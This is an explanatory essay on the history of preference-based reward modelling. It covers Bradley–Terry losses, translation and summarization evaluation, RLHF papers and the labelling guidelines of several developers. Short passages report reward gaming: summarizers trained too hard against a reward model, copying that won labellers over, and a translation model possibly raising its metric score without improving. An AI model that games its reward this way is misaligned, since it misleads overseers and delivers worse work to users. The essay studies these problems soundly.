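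For each comparison, let y_w be the answer the person preferred and y_l the other one. Developers train the reward model to minimise

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the person's choice. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31.

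| Preferred answer's lead | Probability of the person's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

As with TrueSkill, surprising results have more effect. The push to separate the two scores equals 1 minus the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins, so it is 0.27 when that answer's score is 1 point higher than the other's and 0.73 when it is 1 point lower.

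The loss compares only answers to the same prompt. If every answer to one prompt scored 5 points higher, the loss would be unchanged, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't mean the first answer is better. Each score also rests on less evidence than in WMT, where a system took part in about 8,250 comparisons on average in 2016. An answer in a preference dataset may appear in only one, so its score depends mostly on what the reward model has learned from other answers.

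WMT could largely ignore the dependence between pairs, but it caused a problem in training reward models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model was in effect training on the same text eight times.

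They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch and averaging their losses. The model then updates once for the whole ranking, and a ranking of nine doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four. This also takes less computation. For a ranking of nine, the model scores each answer once instead of scoring two answers for each of 36 pairs.

### Ties, margins and leaderboards

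The basic Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. Developers can discard them, but Sakaguchi and colleagues objected that if judges nearly always consider two systems equal, the ranking should reflect this. If A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 4 and they tie in 90, discarding the ties gives A a win rate of 60%, the same as if it had won 60 out of 100 with no ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both systems gives A 51%. A third option is to add a threshold to the model, as Hopkins and May did, so that it predicts a tie when the difference between the systems is small.

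If labellers record how much better an answer is, developers can also use this information in training. Lambert includes a preference margin among the variants of the standard reward model. Meta used one for Llama 2 in 2023:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

The margin m was larger when labellers had marked a stronger preference. With m = 1, a lead of 1 point gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta found that this improved accuracy, especially on pairs with a clear difference. However, developers have to decide how many points "much better" should add to the margin. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because it helped less as the data grew.

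Public leaderboards, like WMT, rank whole systems, and they use the same Bradley–Terry model to do it. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or call a tie. The site first used Elo ratings, a chess system that updates after every game, and later fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. It kept the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 10 points means winning only 51.4% of the time. A lead of 1 in the loss table above equals about 174 points on this scale.

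Zouhar and colleagues argue that rankings from fitted models are harder to interpret than a simple average of scores. Like WMT's old rankings, arena ratings do not measure absolute quality. They also depend on which models developers choose to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of 5 points, the best result will be about 8 points too high on average.

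### One scale for judges who disagree

All these methods combine judgements from different people into one scale. Hopkins and May state that a system's ability has meaning only for a particular group of judges and a particular kind of text. Their model treats disagreement as random noise, which works well when judges are careless. In 2010, the crowd workers agreed on only 46.6% of comparisons, while the experts agreed on 65.8%. Still, Hopkins and May's model trained on the crowd's judgements predicted the experts' judgements almost as well as a simpler method trained on the experts' own data.

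Treating disagreement as noise works less well when people consistently want different things. Bojar and colleagues had six people compare CU-BOJAR and another Czech system, CU-TECTO, on the same 63 sentences. Together they preferred CU-BOJAR 125 times and CU-TECTO 118 times, so a fitted model would score the systems almost equally. But one person favoured CU-BOJAR by 32 to 20, another favoured CU-TECTO by 18 to 11, and all six gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. The individual differences could be due to chance, or they could reflect different priorities, since CU-TECTO's output was fairly grammatical but its word choice was poor.

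A single scale can favour the answer that is worse for people on average. Suppose six users in ten prefer a brief answer by 2 points on their own Bradley–Terry scales, while the other four prefer a detailed answer by 4 points. The first group chooses the brief answer 88% of the time and the second group 2%, so it wins 54% of comparisons overall. A reward model trained on these choices would score the brief answer higher. But the detailed answer is better by an average of 0.4 points (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2), if different people's scales are comparable. Strong preferences get too little weight because doubling the lead from 2 to 4 points raises the chance of choosing the preferred answer only from 88% to 98%.

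Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang analysed this problem in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), assuming each user's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model. They proved that in the worst case, RLHF leaves users much less satisfied on average than the best available policy would. The gap depends partly on which pairs of answers the labellers compared. This theoretical result doesn't show how large the gap is in practice.

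One remedy is to give each user a separate scale. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) trains several basic reward functions and gives each user a different weighted sum of them. A new user's weights could be estimated from about ten comparisons, and people preferred the personalised answers to the default ones 67% of the time. The method still assumes that a few shared functions can describe what everyone wants.

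## How did human judgements of text become a training signal?

The shared tasks used human judgements to rank finished systems. Training a system on such judgements requires a way to score new text as a person would. Translation and summarization researchers approached this problem by fitting automatic metrics to human judgements, and later tried to train systems on users' ratings. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does well, used people's comparisons to learn rewards for robots and video games.

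### Metrics fitted to human judgements

BLEU and ROUGE are fixed formulas, but other metrics have adjustable weights, which developers set using the human rankings that WMT released. Denkowski and Lavie tuned one version of Meteor 1.3 (2011), a metric that also counts synonyms as matches, to agree with human rankings. They made another version for tuning translation systems, which worked better than BLEU in a test on Urdu–English. For BEER (2014), Stanojević and Sima'an used pairs of translations ranked by WMT judges to learn weights that gave the preferred translation the higher score. Developers now train reward models in much the same way. Sellam, Das and Parikh trained BLEURT (2020), a metric built on a pretrained language model, on WMT's direct assessment scores.

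Researchers also fitted summarization metrics to the Pyramid and responsiveness scores from TAC 2008 and 2009, according to *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019). These metrics beat ROUGE only slightly, and only if they compared the summary with a human-written reference. That limits their use in training to texts that someone has already summarized.

### Translation systems that learned from single scores

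Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trained a translation system using only scores for its own translations, without giving it correct ones. "Bandit" refers to slot machines, where a gambler who pulls one lever learns what it pays but not what the others would have paid. Users of a translation website give similarly limited feedback, since they may rate the translation they see but will rarely write a better one.

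The experiment simulated user feedback with BLEU scores, calculated from a reference translation that the system couldn't see. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended the approach to neural translation, again with simulated feedback.

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a shared task that WMT ran on this problem in 2017. Teams started with systems trained mostly on news and had to adapt them to German product descriptions. For each of almost 1.3 million sentences, an online service sent the German text, received one English translation and returned a BLEU score. The system could then adjust itself before the next sentence.

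Few systems gained much. Only one of the five learning systems that had a non-learning counterpart beat it on total score, averaging 0.18 per sentence against 0.17. A system trained on the hidden references averaged 0.60. The total also includes the poor translations a learner tries along the way, and on some other measures the learners caught up. The feedback was unreliable too. The reference for "für starke, glänzende nägel" ("for strong, shiny nails") was "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine", so an accurate translation would have got a low score.

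In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber made simulated scores coarser, more variable and skewed to resemble human ones, and their system still improved. Real ratings could be harder to learn from. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) reports a failed attempt to learn from 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale that users of a shopping site had given to translated product titles, although similar methods worked with simulated scores for the same kind of text. Indirect evidence from users' searches worked better.

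### Ratings and comparisons of the same translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked which kind of feedback people give most reliably and which is most useful for training. They translated German subtitles of TED talks into English with two systems, one general and one adapted to talks. They selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but scored very differently on an automatic metric.

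Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen compared the pairs and chose the better translation or "no preference". All were fluent in both languages and saw the German sentence but no reference translation. The instructions were two sentences long. A quarter of the items appeared twice, in different sections, to measure how consistent each student was.

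Kreutzer and colleagues trained two reward estimators, both small neural networks, one on each set of judgements. One learned to predict a translation's average rating, and the other learned from the pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula. The team then trained the general translation system to produce translations that an estimator scored highly.

| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
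| Alpha between raters | 0.23 (0.28 standardized) | 0.24 |
| Average alpha within one rater | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Alpha between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |
| Alpha without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Estimator's correlation with the edits needed to match a reference (−1 is best) | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

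Agreement between raters was about the same in both formats. Students were more consistent with themselves when they compared translations, but there were so few students that the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). Ratings had a practical advantage because the researchers could standardize each student's scores to correct for strictness, and they had no similar correction for comparisons. The students found comparing slightly easier than rating (5.7 against 4.8, where 10 meant very easy). They had trouble rating long sentences with few but serious errors, and choosing between translations that were similar or equally bad.

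Ratings also produced the better estimator and the larger gain in translation. Kreutzer and colleagues attributed this to the ratings' reliability, but one of their simulations suggests that this was not the only reason. When they replaced the students' judgements with BLEU scores, which are perfectly consistent, training on individual scores still beat training on pairs, by 28.2 to 27.8. Perhaps 800 individual scores contain more information than 400 preferences.

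Both estimators depended heavily on BLEU. A thousand judgements were too few to train on alone, so the researchers added 90,000 translations with BLEU scores, which supplied about four in five training batches. The final gain of 1.1 BLEU points was small compared with the 7 points that training on real translations of talks could add, and nobody asked people whether the new translations were better.

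### Comparisons in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them.

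A neural network learned a reward from the answers, again with the Bradley–Terry formula, while the robot practised to earn more of it. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. With 700 comparisons, the robots did almost as well on standard tasks as robots trained on the true reward. One learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

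Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They published no agreement figures to support this. They did test whether comparisons or scores were easier to learn from, using a program that knew the true reward in place of a person, so the feedback contained no human error. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

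The researchers also found that people had to keep judging as the system changed. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

Kreutzer and colleagues took the formula for their pairwise estimator from this paper, so translation research had borrowed from reinforcement learning by 2018. In their experiment, ratings did better than comparisons.

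### Learning a reward for summaries

Böhm and colleagues reused ratings that another team had collected from crowd workers. The data covered 500 news articles, each with one human and four machine summaries, and five workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale. ROUGE scores for individual summaries correlated only weakly with the average ratings, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.29. Böhm and colleagues' best reward model, which took only the article and the summary as input, reached 0.51.

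Böhm and colleagues trained this model on pairs they made from people's ratings, not from direct comparisons of summaries. In each pair, the summary with the higher average rating counted as the preferred one. When trained directly on the ratings, the same model reached 0.49. Comparisons can therefore help in training even when people find ratings just as easy to give, although the difference here was small.

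The team then trained a summarizer on the learned reward and, in a small test, had three people rate its summaries of 20 articles. The summaries averaged 2.20 out of 3. Those from the same summarizer trained on ROUGE averaged 1.75, despite their higher ROUGE scores.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied Christiano's method to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Among other tasks, they trained it to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers hired through Scale AI read a text and chose the best of four summaries, so they didn't have to reread the text for every pair of summaries.

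The researchers first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but gave these up for reasons WMT's organisers would have recognised. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's output changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, labellers could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy instead of reading carefully.

After training on 60,000 labels, the model produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But it mostly copied whole sentences from the text, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. People preferred the text's first three sentences to the model's summary in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

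The instructions told labellers to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, and did not mention copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate and is quick to check. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The labellers had rewarded accuracy, but the researchers wanted a different kind of summary.

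Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers had mainly checked for copying because it let them work faster. The agreement figures fit this explanation. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller did so only 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures). With four choices, chance agreement is 25%, so kappa is about 0.48 for two researchers and 0.17 or 0.28 for a researcher and a labeller. The model was also trained on new labels as they came in, so by the time anyone identified a poor labeller, it might already have learned from that person's choices.

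### Closer work with labellers

Many of the same researchers tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They collected labels in large batches so they could check them before training, and worked much more closely with the labellers. Their data came from 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, called a "TL;DR" on the site. More than half of the posts came from one forum about relationships. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

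The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers, then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labellers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw what the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed too often did not continue. The rest could ask questions in a chat room, and the researchers occasionally discussed disagreements with them in video calls. Hourly pay gave labellers less reason to rush.

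Before reading the post, labellers saw two summaries of it and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions listed what to consider, with the most important first: whether the summary gave the essence of the post, then clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, but gave no fixed rule for weighing these against each other.

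To find out how the trained models had improved, the researchers also had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities, much as DUC had asked separate questions about readability and content:

| Quality | What labellers judged |
|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the post's important information the summary contains |
| Accuracy | Whether its statements match the post. Any statement not in the post limits the mark to 5 |
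| Coherence | How easy the summary is to understand on its own |
| Overall quality | How well it represents the post, including anything else that matters |

Written descriptions explained marks of 1, 4 and 7 for each quality.

To measure agreement, Stiennon and colleagues ignored how confident people were and left out comparisons where either person had no preference. Chance agreement was therefore 50%:

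| Who | Comparisons | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller and researcher | Two summaries by the same small model | 77% |
| Two researchers | Two summaries by the same small model | 73% |
| Labeller and researcher | All training data (estimate) | 73% |
| Two labellers | Training data | 72% |

Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. These figures are too uncertain to show that the first rate was really higher. They do suggest that the labellers' training worked, although the researchers had also kept labellers partly for agreeing with them. When researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%, which means many of the disagreements were not fixed differences in taste.

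In the main result, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat the original posters' summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a much larger model trained only on human-written summaries won 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback still won about 65% after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. Labellers also judged these comparisons, so the models could have learned their particular tastes, but researchers agreed with the labellers 73% of the time on this final test.

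Like Ziegler's labellers, these labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. This time the researchers looked at 20 of the strongest cases and found the choices reasonable. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article. Ziegler's labellers may therefore have had better reasons for preferring copied news sentences than the first explanation suggested.

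Even with good labels, a summarizer could be trained too hard against a reward model. As the researchers trained one harder against an earlier reward model, people liked its summaries more at first, but eventually higher rewards went with worse summaries. Optimizing for ROUGE had the same problem, but the summaries stopped improving sooner and at a lower quality. The researchers limited the damage by penalizing the summarizer for moving too far from its starting model.

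### What the later work inherited

Citations, reused data and shared authors show which ideas researchers demonstrably took from the shared tasks:

| Work | Documented link to WMT, DUC or TAC |
|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues (2017) | Ran as a WMT task. Cited the crowd study by Graham and colleagues that supported direct assessment |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Used WMT translation data and cited metrics developed for WMT, but not its papers on human evaluation |
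| Christiano and colleagues | None found |
| Böhm and colleagues | Tested a metric approach developed on TAC judgements. Gurevych was an author of both |
| Ziegler and colleagues | No evaluation papers from WMT, DUC or TAC |
| Stiennon and colleagues | No WMT findings or DUC and TAC overviews |

The link to translation research is clear but indirect. Ziegler and colleagues cite Nguyen's and Kreutzer's experiments, and Stiennon and colleagues cite the study of shopping-site ratings. Both papers also cite Böhm and Christiano. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on the Christiano, Ziegler and Stiennon papers from the reinforcement learning side, but neither co-authored the translation studies described here.

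There is no evidence that preference labelling took its comparisons from WMT. Ziegler and colleagues based the choice on Christiano's work and their own trouble with ratings, and Stiennon and colleagues supported it with a paper on evaluating dialogue. WMT's organisers had abandoned rating scales a decade earlier for similar reasons, so the two groups probably reached the same conclusion separately. The quality ratings probably also arose separately. Coverage and coherence appear in DUC too, but the OpenAI team cites no DUC guidelines and says it developed its instructions from its own trial comparisons. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, since ideas can also spread through conversation or other papers.

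*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), written by translation researchers, objected that the newer work by Christiano, Ziegler and Stiennon had not evaluated the reliability of its preference data. The objection is overstated, because Ziegler and Stiennon both published agreement rates. But neither systematically compared ratings and preferences on the same texts, as Kreutzer had.

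### Preference training in translation

Translation researchers have since adopted preference training, often without asking people for new preferences. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), Xu and colleagues took three translations of each source sentence, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by their own model, and scored them with metrics trained on human judgements. They treated the highest-scoring translation as preferred and the lowest as rejected, then trained their model on the pair without a separate reward model. Unbabel also used preference training in developing its Tower+ models (2025).

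Google trained TranslateGemma (2026) using reinforcement learning with several reward models, including MetricX-QE, a version of MetricX that needs no reference translation. The MetricX metrics were trained on scores from WMT's judges, so judgements collected to rank translation systems now help to train new ones.

Such training can also make the metrics less trustworthy as tests. In Kanojia and colleagues' analysis of the 2026 WMT data, MetricX scored TranslateGemma above GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while people scored it far below them. TranslateGemma may have learned to raise its MetricX score without translating better. But the team that submitted its translations had also used MetricX to choose them, which would favour translations that the metric overrated even if no system had trained on it.

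## What are preference labellers asked to do?

Stiennon's labellers could check a summary against the post it summarized. Labellers who judge a chatbot's answers usually have only the question to check them against, and the question might call for a poem, a travel plan or a piece of code. The developer has to tell them what makes one answer better than another, or let them decide for themselves.

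### What labellers see and record

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers judged answers for InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from people who had tried earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website. Labellers had to work out what each person wanted, and skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. They first rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to the same prompt, usually four to nine of them. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but dropped the ties before training the reward model.

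*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, collected preferences during live conversations. Labellers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two answers and pressed one of a row of buttons ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The conversation then continued from the chosen answer. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

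In a separate task called red teaming, the same company's labellers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer at each turn, which made conversations steadily more harmful. Bai and colleagues came to think this practice had made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have labellers mostly pick the better answer.

Meta's labellers also wrote their own prompts. For *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), they saw two answers from different versions of the model, had to choose one, and then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta chose pairs over other formats mainly to get more varied prompts. Its helpfulness reward model later predicted the labeller's choice for 81% of the "significantly better" pairs and 55% of the "negligibly better" ones, so the grades did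 separate clear preferences from close calls.

Labellers for Llama 2 judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, with separate guidelines, because an answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb. In the safety tasks, labellers recorded whether only the preferred answer was safe (18% of pairs), both were (47%) or neither was (35%). Meta left out any pair in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

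For *HelpSteer2*, an open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had labellers score each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and pass or fail it for safety. The labellers also compared the two answers to each prompt, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Labellers could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they could reject both answers if both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

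| Project | Who wrote the prompts | Answers shown | What the labeller recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly users of OpenAI's models | 4 to 9 | A 1–7 rating and yes-or-no labels for each answer, then a ranking with ties |
| Bai and colleagues | The labellers, in a live chat | 2 at each turn | A choice and its strength |
| Llama 2 | The labellers | 2 | A forced choice in four grades, and in safety tasks which answers were safe |
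| HelpSteer2-Preference | Mostly ChatGPT users who had shared their chats | 2 | Ratings for each answer, a forced choice in three grades and a written reason |

Labellers who write their own prompts know what they wanted, whereas OpenAI's labellers had to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. But labellers who write their own prompts may not ask for the same things as real users.

### What makes an answer better

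OpenAI asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, which includes "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", and doesn't ramble. A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, the answer should correct the premise. A harmless answer causes no physical, psychological or social harm and doesn't damage property, institutions or the environment.

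These aims conflict, and OpenAI changed their order of priority between training and evaluation. Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models, because this was what the researchers "really care about". Using the second order in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which Ouyang and colleagues left for later.

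Under an exception in the evaluation instructions, labellers could prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical advice or a loan application. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that labellers ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

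Bai and colleagues largely let labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They did tell labellers that lying isn't helpful, and in a page of advanced instructions they warned them to be "very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false". In one of the page's examples, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. An exact figure is a terrible answer, because the model can't know it. Refusing to guess is good, and refusing but adding a rough estimate is better.

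Touvron and colleagues told labellers to choose "based on provided criteria", but they don't list the criteria for helpfulness in the paper. They do summarize Meta's instructions to the people who wrote example answers for training. Those answers had to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and the writers had to put harmlessness first if the prompt could lead to a problematic answer.

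Nvidia published the most detailed rules. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, labellers compared answers on instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order of priority. If two answers were equal on all four, they chose the shorter one. In one worked example, a user asks for a list whose items start from a lower-case "d". An answer that starts from a capital "D" and gets some facts about respiration wrong is "much worse" than one with neither error.

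Seven months later, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) changed the order so that labellers first rated each answer's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. The difference between the two ratings set the strength of the preference, with a gap of at least 2 for "much better". Correctness came next, and labellers had to weigh the effect of errors instead of counting them. The paper's example is the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England and gets both right.

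### One prompt under six sets of instructions

In this invented example, a user asks for three short steps that explain rainbows to an eight-year-old.

Answer A is: "1. Sunlight looks white, but it's made of lots of colours. 2. When it goes into a raindrop, the colours spread out. 3. They bounce off the clouds and into your eyes." The third step is wrong because the light bounces off the back of the raindrop.

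Answer B reads, "Sunlight refracts on entering a droplet, reflects internally and refracts again on leaving. Since the refractive index varies with wavelength, each colour emerges at a slightly different angle." This is accurate, but it isn't in three steps and an eight-year-old wouldn't understand it.

| Instructions | Likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | A | Helpfulness comes first |
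| InstructGPT, final evaluation | B | Truthfulness comes first, and one false step in three is probably more than a slight lapse |
| Bai and colleagues | B if the labeller spots the error, otherwise A | Labellers use their own judgement but should not reward falsehoods |
| Llama 2 | Unclear | Meta did not publish the criteria |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | A | Following instructions ranks above correctness |
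| HelpSteer3-Preference | The answer with the higher rating for overall helpfulness | The labeller weighs the false step against the difficult language |

Even detailed rules can conflict. *HelpSteer2-Preference* counts an answer as "much better" if it is correct and the other isn't, but also if it follows all the instructions and the other doesn't. If A follows all the instructions but is incorrect, and B is correct but misses an instruction, each answer is "much better" under one of the rules. The order of priorities points to A, but labellers would still have to decide how strongly to prefer it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* avoids this contradiction by using one overall rating, which leaves labellers to weigh correctness against following instructions.

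In Bai and colleagues' study, the result depends on what the labeller happens to know, and many adults could miss the mistake about the clouds. Despite the advanced instructions, the researchers did not expect labellers to do much fact-checking, and they found that labellers often preferred answers with broken web addresses.

### More to decide and less to check

WMT's judges had far shorter instructions than Nvidia's labellers, whose guidelines run to several pages. The LDC scales used a word or two for each level, and relative ranking had a single line. Translation judges could manage with less because they could see from the original or a reference what the translation had to contain. Adequacy had one meaning, even if judges applied it inconsistently. For a chatbot's answer, adequacy splits into accuracy, completeness, following instructions and guessing what the user wanted. An answer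 can do well on one and badly on another, and labellers have to combine them all, along with safety, into a single preference.

Without a reference, labellers have to find the facts themselves. Nvidia let them use a search engine but not a chatbot, and had them skip many prompts that would have been hard to judge. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, these included requests for medical, legal or financial advice, questions that needed information from after July 2024, and anything involving code unless the labeller was a programmer. These exclusions make the remaining judgements more trustworthy, but a reward model trained on them gets no examples of the medical and legal questions where mistakes may do the most harm.

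It is also unclear how well labellers distinguish the properties. In *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness scores but only 0.06 with verbosity scores. Wang and colleagues explain the high correlation by saying that nearly all the answers were coherent, so accuracy decided which ones were helpful. But labellers gave all the scores for an answer together, so one impression may have influenced both helpfulness and correctness, as may have happened with adequacy and fluency at WMT in 2007. If so, the five scores contain less information than they appear to.

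### Who gets the job

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a website for freelancers. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged text that might upset people, and OpenAI compared their flags with its researchers'.
- They ranked answers, which OpenAI also compared with its researchers' rankings.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which researchers marked from 1 to 7.
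- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 on the third. The fourth was meant to get a varied team, since the company could not legally hire by demographic group. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. All 19 said the instructions were clear about what to do.

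Meta gave candidate labellers four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the second, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of 42 questions about sensitive topics and how to rank answers. In the third, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. Finally, they wrote answers to at least six prompts and needed an average mark above 4.

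Both companies therefore chose people partly because they already agreed with the developer. WMT picked its judges mainly for their languages or translation expertise, and did not require them to agree with the organisers about particular translations. Testing for agreement excludes people who misunderstand the task, but also people who understand it and want something different from a chatbot. High agreement among those who pass is therefore weaker evidence that users in general would agree.

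Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers, so they assessed labellers by reading samples of their writing rather than checking their choices between answers. They began with experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk. About 20 of these workers had produced 80% of the data, and the researchers kept the best writers among them. Together with others hired through Upwork, they formed a regular group of about 30. A group this small can strongly influence a model because most of the dataset reflects its members' tastes.

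Nvidia greatly increased the number of labellers over its HelpSteer series of datasets. *HelpSteer* (2023), the first, used about 200 people in the United States, who took a training course and a test on 35 sample answers. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* used more than 6,400 from 77 countries and regions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required labellers to have a relevant degree to judge answers about science and mathematics, work experience in software to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages.

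Specialists can spot errors that other people would miss, but they don't necessarily use the scale in the same way. Scale AI managed the labellers for English prompts and code, and their combined preferences were mostly around "better". A company called Translated managed the labellers for other languages, and most of their combined preferences were close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgements, or that the prompts in other languages may have been easier and the answers more alike. Until someone separates these explanations, "better" may not mean the same thing in both companies' labels.

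### Detailed rules or the labeller's own judgement

Bai and colleagues kept their definitions loose because they thought human feedback was most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller one checked more carefully. Strict rules would have been hard to enforce, because every conversation was different and there was no fixed set of correct choices to compare against.

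The argument for detailed rules is that if the developer doesn't settle the conflicts between accuracy, helpfulness and safety, each labeller will do it differently, as DUC's judges did when they gave content and structure very different weights in their overall marks. Written rules also let outsiders see what a model was trained to do. While collecting *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia clarified edge cases, such as whether an answer should be consistent with earlier turns of the conversation. Agreement on helpfulness rose considerably, though the company also added more labellers and checks at the same time.

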